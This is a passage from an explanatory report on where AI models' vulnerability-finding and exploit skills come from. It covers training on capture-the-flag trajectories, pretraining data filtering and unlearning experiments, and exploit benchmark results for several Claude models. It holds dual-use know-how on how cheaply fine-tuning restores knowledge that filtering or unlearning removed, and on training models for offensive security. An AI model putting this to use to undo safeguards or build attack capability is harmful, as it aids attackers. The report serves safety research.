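Solved tasks are closer to hands-on work, because both the training examples and the tests involve using a command line. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with 6,188 public write-ups of capture-the-flag tasks. It had no working copies of the original tasks, so it used the general model DeepSeek-V3 to simulate attempts at them. One copy of the model acted as the player and another imitated the computer's responses. The second copy had access to the write-up and the answer, and could give a hint when the player got stuck. The resulting training set contained 9,464 simulated attempts, all of which ended with the right answer.

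The same team built CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 tasks that run on real software. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* that DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder solved 274 of the tasks. The team kept 486 of the successful trajectories for training.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on each set. They tested the models on 323 other tasks, of which 91 were at high-school level, 192 at university level and 40 at professional level. The table shows the percentage solved.

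| Model | Before | After 486 CTF-Dojo trajectories | After 9,464 Cyber-Zero trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

After training on the Cyber-Zero data, the largest model solved 108 tasks, up from 71. Of the 37 additional tasks, 15 were at high-school level, 17 at university level and 5 at professional level. Cyber-Zero left out write-ups from the competitions that supplied the test tasks, so the model probably didn't improve simply by reading the answers during this training. It could still have read some of them in pretraining, but it would have had that advantage before this training too.

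Training on CTF-Dojo's data gave the 32-billion-parameter model 87% of the gain it got from Cyber-Zero's data, with about a twentieth as many trajectories. The 8-billion-parameter model got only 57% of the gain. This would make sense if the larger model already had more relevant ability and needed fewer examples to use it. However, the datasets differ in more than size, because real computers produced the responses in CTF-Dojo's trajectories, while a model made up those in Cyber-Zero's.

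As with VulnLLM-R, both training sets also carry over ability from the models that produced them. The largest Cyber-Zero model solved 33.4% of the test tasks, slightly more than the 30.3% solved by its teacher, DeepSeek-V3. This may be partly because it learned only from successes, some of which were made possible by hints based on people's write-ups. A Cyber-Zero trajectory therefore has at least two sources, a human-written text and the abilities of DeepSeek-V3, and the test scores do not show how much each contributed.

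### Checking whether the trajectories taught anything new

One check is to give the untrained model many more attempts. If it has probability $p$ of solving a task on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.02$, the chance of solving the task at least once is 2% in one attempt, about 10% in five and 87% in a hundred. Suppose training raises $p$ to 0.5. On a test that allows one attempt, the success rate would jump from 2% to 50%, even though the untrained model could already solve the task given enough tries. Allowing many attempts works for capture-the-flag tasks because a model can hardly guess a hidden string, whereas on a multiple-choice test it would eventually guess every answer.

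Zhuo and colleagues ran a short version of this check on the Cyber-Zero models, with up to five attempts per task. Before the training, Qwen3-14B solved 2.0% of the university-level tasks in one attempt and 3.0% in two. After it, the model solved 7.7% and 9.6%. The trained model stayed ahead through five attempts, so a few extra attempts can't replace the training. But five attempts are too few to distinguish a model that can't solve a task from one that solves it one time in fifty. A few hundred attempts would distinguish them much better.

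Another check is to put the missing information into the prompt without changing the model. Zhuo and colleagues did this for the CTF-Dojo tasks, using write-ups with the answers blacked out. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 17.2% to 24.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 36.2% to 46.4%. Only 150 of the 658 tasks had a matching write-up, so the effect on those tasks was presumably larger. On the additional tasks they solved, the models could evidently carry out a solution once they had the right idea, but had lacked a piece of knowledge or at least had failed to think of it.

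The researchers used the same trick to collect more successful trajectories for training, then removed the write-ups from the finished records. They checked a fifth of the records to make sure the model's reasoning did not repeat the hints. Removing the write-ups makes better training examples, since the model has to learn to reach the idea without help, but it also makes tracing harder. Someone searching the training data for the source of a technique would find a model apparently working it out alone, with no sign of the write-up that explained it.

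Some results suggest that the trajectories taught working habits more than facts. Qwen3-14B's success rate on the university-level tasks was 5.7% after training on one Cyber-Zero trajectory per write-up and 9.9% after training on three. The extra trajectories came from the same write-ups, so they added little new security information from people, but they showed the model other routes to the answer, including mistakes and recoveries. They also increased the total amount of training, so a fair control would repeat the single trajectories until the amounts matched.

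Part of the gain may come from learning to follow the test's instructions. Zhuo and colleagues also trained SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model that other researchers had specialised for repairing software. Before the Cyber-Zero training, it solved none of the 323 tasks, largely because it failed to follow the instructions. Afterwards it solved 16.7%, the largest gain of any model in the study. A general Qwen2.5 model of the same size rose from 10.8% to 16.8%. Since the two models' final scores were nearly equal, most of the specialised model's extra gain probably came from learning to follow the instructions.

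For the same reason, its initial score of zero is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that software engineering skill does not transfer to security. The 32-billion-parameter version is better evidence, since it could follow basic instructions and still solved only 12.7%, against 23.2% for the general model. That comparison shows that narrow training on software repair can hurt security performance, but not that knowledge of code is unimportant, because the general model was also trained on plenty of code.

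Learning the format can't explain all of the improvement. Training on 100 CTF-Dojo trajectories left Qwen3-14B at 19.8%, slightly below its score before this training, while training on all 486 raised it to 25.7%. If the model had only needed to learn how to enter commands, the first 100 trajectories should have produced most of the gain.

It would help to test the trained models in an unfamiliar scaffold, because a security skill should still work when a command is renamed. Zhuo and colleagues wrote the Cyber-Zero trajectories in the format of one scaffold and ran the tests in an improved version of it, which they also used for CTF-Dojo. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) summarises a study called PIPE, which covered 16 environments unrelated to this work. PIPE found that models trained on trajectories did much worse after small changes to the interface, while models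 without such training stayed largely stable.

An equally useful control would train the same Qwen3 models on trajectories from ordinary computer tasks, with the same teacher, format and number of examples. Subtracting this control's gain from the gain with hacking trajectories would show how much the security content contributed. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that cyber risk comes mainly from general reasoning and coding ability, and that removing examples of exploits would not eliminate that risk. Theirs is a position paper and offers no experiment on this point. Anthropic explains Mythos Preview's abilities similarly. The large effect of a few hundred examples in the capture-the-flag experiments is compatible with this view, but also with the model having learned a modest number of important techniques.

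### Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning needs no solved examples, but as with OpenVul, the model must succeed on some attempts before it can learn. Its existing ability therefore limits what it can learn this way, at least at first.

Mayoral-Vilches summarises several projects of this kind. In one, Random-Crypto, reinforcement learning on 5,000 automatically generated cryptography tasks raised the share of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B solved within eight attempts from 35% to 88%. The untrained model might also reach 88% if it had more attempts. The formula above implies that it would need 40 if every task were equally hard for it. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more than 40 and might never solve some of them. Running the untrained model that many times would show how much of the gain was greater reliability rather than a new skill.

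Another project, PrivEsc-LLM, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain higher permissions on Linux systems, first on 1,000 trajectories and then by reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 95.8% of runs on 12 test scenarios held out from training, within 1.7 percentage points of Claude Opus 4.6. Measuring how much the reinforcement learning contributed would require comparing that score with the model's score after training on the trajectories alone. Part of the final score would still be due to whatever produced the trajectories.

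Results can also depend on how exploits are scored. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* that training an 8-billion-parameter model on curated data improved the quality of its exploits by over 42.5%. That figure is based on another model's judgment, not on running the exploits.

### Logs of real security work

Unlike capture-the-flag tasks, real security work often has no known answer or clear end. The CAI Dataset records what people ask models to do in practice. The company Alias Robotics collected it over 14 months through CAI, its open-source program for running security agents. Mayoral-Vilches counts 230,935 session logs containing about 26 million user prompts, from 16,768 IP addresses in 123 countries. The average log has about 113 prompts, which suggests that many sessions were long collaborations between a person and a model.

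The sessions include penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), bank assessments, searches for bugs that companies pay to hear about, and training exercises. They record failed and successful steps, tool output, and people's requests to resume earlier work. An automatic classifier labelled 36.4% of the prompts as offensive, 27.5% as business or software integration, and 4.4% as defensive. It also found signs of an attacker's intent in 20.1%, a category that overlaps with the offensive one. These labels are rough, and an authorised tester's requests can look much like a criminal's.

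People also routinely pasted working passwords, access tokens and the names of live systems into their prompts. A model trained on the raw logs could learn those secrets. Alias Robotics gives the data only to partner organisations and selected customers, so most researchers can't check what a model trained on it has learned.

Mayoral-Vilches presents the collection as a response to the PentestGPT project's earlier finding that a lack of expert trajectories, not the capability of base models, limits performance in security. The Cyber-Zero results suggest that both matter. After training on 9,464 simulated trajectories, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 23.2% of the tasks, slightly more than the 22.0% that the 32-billion-parameter version solved without this training. Real trajectories might help more. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same base model, one on real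 trajectories and the other on an equal amount of simulated ones, and testing both on tasks from neither source.

If training on the logs made another model better at finding vulnerabilities, researchers would still have to work out whether it had learned from the people in these sessions or from the models they were using. Those people worked with 4,187 differently named models, many of them run by commercial providers. A log in which someone finds a vulnerability combines that person's requests and corrections with the work of a model that already had considerable skill.

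## Experiments that remove data or knowledge

Adding security data to a finished model measures how much that data adds to what the model already knew. To find out what a model would lose without the data, researchers have to leave it out from the start. They train two models with the same design, size and amount of training, but remove the data in question from one model's training set. If that model does worse, the missing data caused the difference. This is the most direct test of influence, and it works even when the removed text has no obvious connection to the skill.

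For example, researchers could train one twin without any articles on buffer overflows and then give both twins many functions like `save_name`. If both noticed the unchecked copies equally often, the articles were unnecessary, perhaps because the filtered twin had learned the same thing from C manuals. The experiment would understate the articles' importance if the filter missed half of them, and overstate it if the filter also deleted C manuals. Researchers would also need to replace the deleted text with other text so that both twins get the same amount of training.

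No published experiment appears to have removed material on vulnerabilities from a model's pretraining data and then tested whether the model could still find flaws in code. Few teams can afford to pretrain a model twice, and most that have done so removed material on biology or medicine.

### Removing documents about biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep openly released models from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. It measured this with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge in subjects such as virology and genetic engineering.

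Their filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. A program then searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared 91.58% of the pretraining set. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether each contained the unwanted knowledge. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including ordinary biology, so that it could tell a dangerous paper from a harmless one. Running it took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

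The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that the word search had caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The "weak filter" model had the same pretraining data as the "strong filter" model, but the classifier cleared some of the midtraining documents that the word search had caught, so the researchers removed only 4.96% of all midtraining documents. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models also trained on 550 billion tokens.

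The team trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25%. Filtering lowered the knowledge this test measures about as well as the best safeguards that developers add after training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Models can sometimes pick the right multiple-choice option without knowing the answer, so the team also made versions of the test with fewer such shortcuts.

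O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with other safeguards. This result is useful for tracing because a model that still had the knowledge but had been trained not to output it should recover quickly. Slow recovery suggests that the filtered models had never learned it.

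The experiment is less informative about which documents mattered. The strong filter was designed to remove more than necessary, including text that the classifier would have let through, so the result shows the effect of removing a broad range of biology text. To identify which parts mattered, researchers would have to train more models, each with a smaller portion of that text removed.

The filtered models could also use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A model looking for vulnerabilities often works with tools, so a filtered one might look up what `strcpy` does. A fair test of a security filter would therefore have to measure the model both with and without access to reference material.

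### Removing single tokens

Removing whole documents is imprecise, because an otherwise irrelevant page can contain a useful sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. A model could pick up security knowledge in the same way. A long forum thread about printing names might contain one comment explaining why `strcpy` is dangerous, and a document filter would have to delete the whole thread or keep the comment.

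Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They labelled individual tokens as medical or not using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features. They then used those labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run, and applied it to the training text. In a sentence about a company that makes insulin pumps, the classifier might mark "insulin" and leave the rest unmarked.

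They handled the marked tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the model could read a marked token as context but was not trained to predict it. With removal, a placeholder replaced the token, so the model never read it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about a medical word from reading it.

The cutoff for marking tokens involves a trade-off. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data after filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

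They also trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown in training:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

Here $C$ is the computing used to train the filtered model, $\ell$ is its error in predicting medical text, and $C_0(\ell)$ is the computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. If a filtered model used 600 units of computing and an unfiltered model would need only 20 to reach the same error, the slowdown is 30. For the largest models, document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30, and token removal produced one of more than 7,000. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

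Text prediction measures the use of medical knowledge only indirectly, so the researchers also asked the 1.8-billion-parameter models questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop on other subjects. The token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one when writing their own answers to common health questions. The researchers couldn't use smaller models for these tests because even the unfiltered ones scored too low for filtering to reduce their scores much.

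Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that a small model improves at predicting virology papers mostly because it is learning English, which it can do from any text. A large model has already learned English well, so more of its further improvement has to come from text about viruses.

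This is a reason to expect specialised data to matter more in a frontier model than small experiments suggest. But the effect is measured against an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that their bigger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. A developer could successfully filter a very large model's training data and still end up with a model more capable in those subjects than last year's unfiltered model.

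### How much training restores the skill

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computing it takes to undo the effect of filtering a model's training data. Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as other language models learn to predict words. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others on all but the viral ones.

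Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The researchers also had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. Filtering lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters, about twice the drop at 650 million.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows how much computing this required, in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations each).

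| Parameters | To restore prediction of viral sequences | To restore ranking of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

Recovery cost much more in larger models, partly because each training step takes more computing and partly because they had more to regain, but the most expensive case used less than $80 of rented computer time. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the long fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. A filter that resists ten times as much fine-tuning as other safeguards can therefore still be cheap to undo, though these prices assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to use it.

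In the protein models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the collection, while the widest removed 4.8%. The narrowest filter still had nearly two thirds of the widest filter's effect on viral sequences, which suggests that a small part of a dataset can account for most of a measured skill. However, the result depends on the test, because one family of viruses accounted for most of the difference.

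The filtered models also recovered some of the lost ability without any of the removed data. When the team increased the size of its models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at ranking viral mutations, a rough estimate with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model, but only 33% on a separate set of viral tests. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. A similar recovery might happen if a developer filtered security text and then trained the model heavily on ordinary debugging.

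Most of these comparisons use one training run per model, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance. If a filtered security model regained its skill after a few dollars' worth of training, the filtered text could still have been important, because the new training would have supplied the same kind of text again.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make recovery harder than filtering alone does. While pretraining on filtered text, they interleaved steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that was only filtered to catch up with an unfiltered one. This method may be a better safeguard, but it is poorly suited to tracing because it also trains the model to do badly on medical text. Comparing that model with an unfiltered one would therefore exaggerate how much the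 medical text had contributed.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model without pretraining a new one. In 2024, researchers published the WMDP test and proposed unlearning as a way to reduce misuse. The test's multiple-choice questions include a set on cybersecurity as well as the biology set that O'Brien and colleagues used. A lower score on the cybersecurity set would suggest that a model could recall less about security, but it would not show whether the model could trace an unchecked length through a real program. Models from 2024 were also much worse at that task than models from 2026.

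Later work found that unlearning is easy to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undid earlier safeguards of this kind. Rathi and Radford found that their token filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as a leading unlearning method.

Roland and colleagues compared unlearning with filtering in a small experiment on children's stories. They scored a model's knowledge of a story topic as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error, so a score of 1 means the knowledge is intact. Filtering out four topics gave an average score of 0.78. Unlearning them with MaxEnt, a method that makes the model uncertain about the chosen text, gave 0.84. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 128 short passages per topic. This restored almost all of the unlearned models' knowledge, raising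 their score to 0.98, while the filtered models rose to 0.87.

One explanation is that later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model, a view O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research. If so, unlearning might hide security knowledge without deleting it.

Even if unlearning were permanent, it would be weak evidence about where a skill came from. The procedure needs sample texts about the unwanted knowledge, but they don't have to come from the model's training data. For example, a developer could suppress a model's knowledge of buffer overflows using newly written articles on the subject. A drop in the model's score would show that the procedure had suppressed knowledge the model had, but the model might have learned it from C manuals.

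### The nearest experiment on security

Roland and colleagues also ran the published experiment that comes closest to testing a security filter. They trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text and code. They then added up to four special collections of about 40 million tokens each. One contained academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, and the other three covered virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Some models trained on only one of these collections and some on none, so they serve as versions of the full model with some or all of the collections filtered out of the training data.

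Models trained without papers on a subject became worse at predicting papers about it, while their performance on general text stayed close to that of the unfiltered model. But the security filter was much narrower than a developer would want. The filtered models still trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code in other languages and 13.4 billion tokens of educational web text. The researchers do not describe removing security pages from the web text. The security papers made up only a quarter of a percent of the training data, and a model trained without them could still have learned about `strcpy` from the rest.

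The test was also very different from finding vulnerabilities. In a sample security sentence shown by Roland and colleagues, the words that became harder to predict include "attack" and "misclassify", because the sentence is about fooling a machine-learning model. A model could get worse at predicting that sentence and remain just as good at spotting a missing length check. The team did not ask any of its models to find a flaw in code, and models of that size would probably have failed with or without the papers.

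The experiment mainly tested a substitute for filtering that requires less training. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, give a model a small extra compartment for each chosen subject. When the model trains on a security paper, it uses both its general parameters and the security compartment to make predictions. Training on such papers always updates the compartment but only sometimes updates the general parameters, so most security-specific knowledge collects in the compartment, which the developer can later delete. The models with deleted compartments all came from one training run, and they behaved much like comparable models trained on filtered data.

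A developer could in principle use a method like this for tracing, by keeping separate compartments for fix commits, capture-the-flag write-ups and CVE entries and then testing the model with each one switched off. Four compartments give 16 combinations without retraining. The test would still miss whatever the model had learned about vulnerabilities from ordinary code, and it would depend on correct labels. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, the filtered model scored 0.85 on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove, on the same scale where 1 means full knowledge. GRAM did better, at 0.60, apparently because unlabelled papers also tended to train the matching compartment.

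According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The closest cases among much larger models are Claude Opus 4.7, whose cyber skill Anthropic reduced, and Claude Opus 5, which received no cyber training.

### Whether the biology results carry over

They may not, because the code and reasoning involved in finding a vulnerability also appear in ordinary debugging. For example, the knowledge of C that exposes the flaw in `save_name` also helps programmers work out why a harmless program crashes. Dangerous biology, by contrast, depends partly on specialised facts, and the documents that contain them tend to use distinctive words.

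This makes even the first stage of a filter difficult. A word such as "pathogen" is rare outside biology, but "overflow" is also a setting in web page design, and "injection" is also a common way of connecting parts of a program. Deleting every page with these words would damage ordinary programming ability. A classifier could use the context, but its designers would still have to decide what to do with a fix commit that shows both how to repair a flaw and how to exploit it. Removing only the flawed version would leave the corrected function in the data, including the length check that a model needs to learn to look for.

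Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that removing examples of exploits would achieve much. They point to attacks on obscure software that was never in the training data, and add that an agent can collect new information while it works. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could also use new information when researchers supplied it.

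The experiments on small models give this argument some support. Most of Yadav and Wilson's models learned more about repairing vulnerabilities from ordinary bug fixes than from the much smaller set of vulnerability repairs, and a filter aimed at security would have left those bug fixes in place.

Filtering can sometimes separate fields that overlap, however. Rathi and Radford removed most of the measured medical ability without noticeably lowering biology scores, even though medicine and biology share a good deal of their subject matter. Their tests mostly measured recall of facts and prediction of text, which may be easier to separate than a skill with many steps.

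Ordinary software training may also be insufficient for security tasks, as suggested by the weak results in Cyber-Zero for the model specialised for software repair. The write-ups that helped models with the CTF-Dojo tasks supplied specific ideas. A filter could plausibly remove such knowledge, for example an unusual technique explained on only a few hundred pages.

Filtering out security text would probably weaken some parts of the skill more than others. A model trained without it would probably not learn the catalogue numbers of flaw types, and might be worse at writing exploits that get past defences. It would probably keep much of its ability to recognize that a 40-character name doesn't fit in 16 bytes. This is a guess from indirect evidence, but it would be fairly easy to test on a model strong enough to find vulnerabilities.

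Such a test would need several models that differ only in what was filtered from their training data. One could be trained without security articles and CVE entries, another without fix commits, and another without capture-the-flag write-ups. A control model would be trained with the same amount of randomly chosen code removed. The researchers could then compare the models on ordinary debugging, finding flaws in unfamiliar projects, and writing exploits. If removing fix commits hurt debugging and flaw-finding equally, the two skills would be hard to separate. If it hurt only flaw-finding, the biology results would look much more relevant.

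*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes developers' efforts to remove vulnerable patterns from training data so that models write safer programs. This filtering could make models better or worse at finding flaws. A model that has rarely seen unchecked copies might notice them more easily because they are unusual, or it might have seen too few to recognize what can go wrong. Researchers who train two models that differ only in this filtering, to compare the safety of the code they generate, could find out by also testing both on finding vulnerabilities.

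### Objections to filtering

Zhuo and colleagues argue that even if filtering works, it doesn't restrain attackers who train their own models or control a copy of an open one. They also point out that a developer has to catch almost all the relevant data, while an attacker can fail many times and still profit from a few successes.

Part of the reply is that few attackers can pretrain a powerful model, so most depend on what others release. If released models lack a skill, an attacker has to collect data to restore it. In biology, finding and preparing the right text may be harder than paying for the computing. This reply is weaker for security, where the material is easy to find. Cyber-Zero, for instance, needed only public write-ups and existing models. Filtering security data might therefore slow down an unskilled attacker but do little to stop an expert. Filtering is still useful as an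 experiment, since the twin only has to lack the data until researchers have tested it.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that filters used to remove weapons research can also remove political history, and that better filters make both easier. They cite reports that Chinese AI companies remove politically "problematic" material before training and keep lists of keywords for the purpose, much like the first stage in *Deep Ignorance*. Post-training can also suppress a subject, but people can often get around the suppression. A model trained without any text about an event can't describe it unless someone supplies the information.

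Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, and they acknowledge that filtering is the hardest of these methods to misuse, because it requires control of the training data and enough money to pretrain a model. The governments and companies that can afford this already know how to search for keywords, so keeping research on biology or security filters secret would probably not hinder them much. Disclosing what developers remove would be more useful, because it would help outsiders tell a security filter from a political one. Ball and Hackemann call for better auditing and for competition among models, so that no single developer decides what everyone can learn.

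Filtering can also affect models whose developers did not choose to filter. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models censored their answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship had already shaped the public text the models were trained on. Searching the developers' training data could not find the missing documents, because the censorship happened before anyone collected the data.

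## What developers report about their strongest models

Developers have released several models that can find zero-days, and have said briefly how much cybersecurity training some of them received. Comparing the models' scores is a crude substitute for the missing filtering experiment, but these models can at least find and exploit flaws in real browsers and operating systems.

### Mythos Preview and the claim that its skills emerged

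Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its best-known result is the rise in working Firefox exploits from two to 181. Another Anthropic test covers both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, using software from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source programs. The model gets an entry point, where a tester can feed data into a program, and tries to cause the most serious crash it can. Carlini and colleagues grade the crashes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over which instructions the program runs next.

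Each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also produced a handful at tiers 3 and 4 and ten at tier 5, a complete takeover, which Opus 4.6 never achieved. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to build complete attacks from vulnerabilities concerned them most in Anthropic's internal testing.

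Anthropic's claim that these skills emerged from general improvements is plausible for some of the vulnerabilities, such as a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. A video frame can consist of many slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". A frame can have so many slices that one of them gets that number, and the program then treats an empty position as a real one and writes outside its memory. Finding this flaw requires knowing how large a number each variable can hold and considering what would happen with a very strange video, which a good programmer might also do when debugging.

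The exploit Mythos Preview wrote for FreeBSD is harder to explain this way. It used return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of code already in the computer's memory. Hardly anyone needs this technique to write or repair ordinary software, but there is a lot of public writing about it. Carlini and colleagues do not claim that Anthropic kept such writing out of pretraining. The general improvements may have made the model better at using specialised knowledge it had picked up there. Anthropic's statement would then be true, but we could infer little from it about which documents the model needed.

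Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities. A news summary, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, turns this into the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train it on security-related tasks. The original statement could be true even if the stronger claim is false, because a developer could train a model on thousands of bug repairs, some of them security fixes, without setting out to teach it security.

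Outsiders could check only part of the evidence in April. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let others confirm later that it already had them. Security professionals hired by Anthropic to review the reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. This agreement is decent evidence that the vulnerabilities are real, but it doesn't show how the model learned to find them.

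### The Opus models, which Anthropic tried to hold back

Anthropic says it tried to selectively reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training, and that it avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks.

Opus 4.7 kept a good deal of skill at cyberattacks despite Anthropic's effort to reduce it. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report on tests and risks published with that model, describes a set of realistic attack tasks that Anthropic wrote to test the model's safeguards. The tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities and developing ransomware, and Anthropic designed them so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them. Measuring the effect of the reduction effort would require a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without it.

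Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are more useful for comparison because Anthropic describes the same policy for both. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any such skill likely comes from general improvements. The card includes results from three tests that Anthropic also ran on other models:

- A newer version of the OSS-Fuzz test has about 830 entry points from 228 projects. The model must find a flaw in a fully patched program and then get as far as it can towards an exploit.
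- The Firefox 147 test starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, sorted into 50 groups. The model gets five trials per group and must write an exploit that copies a secret file. The test leaves out some of the browser's usual defences.
- ExploitBench covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed version and the patch, and earns credit for each of 16 steps towards a full exploit.

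The table also includes Mythos 5, from June 2026, and its successor, Mythos 5.1. The figures for Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published that September.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz, any crash | OSS-Fuzz, targets with top score | Firefox, full exploits in 250 trials | ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 | 99 |
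| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 177 | |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 | 132 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 | 222 |

Anthropic's Mythos 5 card gives the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which Opus 4.8 caused any crash as 61.5%, but its later Opus 5 card gives 38.5%. The two numbers add up to 100, so the Opus 5 card probably gives the share on which the model caused no crash. The table uses 61.5%, which appears in both the text and a chart of the Mythos 5 card. If that is right, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 18 percentage points on this measure, rather than the 41 points implied by the Opus 5 card.

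The OSS-Fuzz percentages also can't be compared with the results from April, because the newer test uses only entry points with known crashing inputs, which presumably makes a crash much easier to find. Mythos Preview crashed 76.7% of the entry points in the newer test, but fewer than a tenth of the 7,000 in the original.

The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the best evidence from any released models that models can get better at exploiting vulnerabilities without deliberate cyber training. Full exploits rose from 22 to 131 on Firefox and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench. If Anthropic followed its stated policy with both models, something other than deliberate cyber training must have caused the increase.

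Most of the Firefox improvement came from models finishing more of the exploits they started. The test gives half credit when a model gains control of a processor register, a small store of data that the processor works with directly. Opus 4.8 got at least that far in 172 trials and completed a full exploit in 22 of them (13%). Opus 5 completed 131 of 218 (60%), and Mythos 5 completed 221 of 225 (98%). Completing an exploit takes a long series of steps that must all work, so better general engineering could plausibly produce an improvement like this.

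Greater persistence was probably not the main reason Opus 5 outperformed Opus 4.8. In half of the ExploitBench runs, the scaffold told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This raised Opus 5's average number of completed steps only from 9.62 to 10.14, while Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 with the same instruction.

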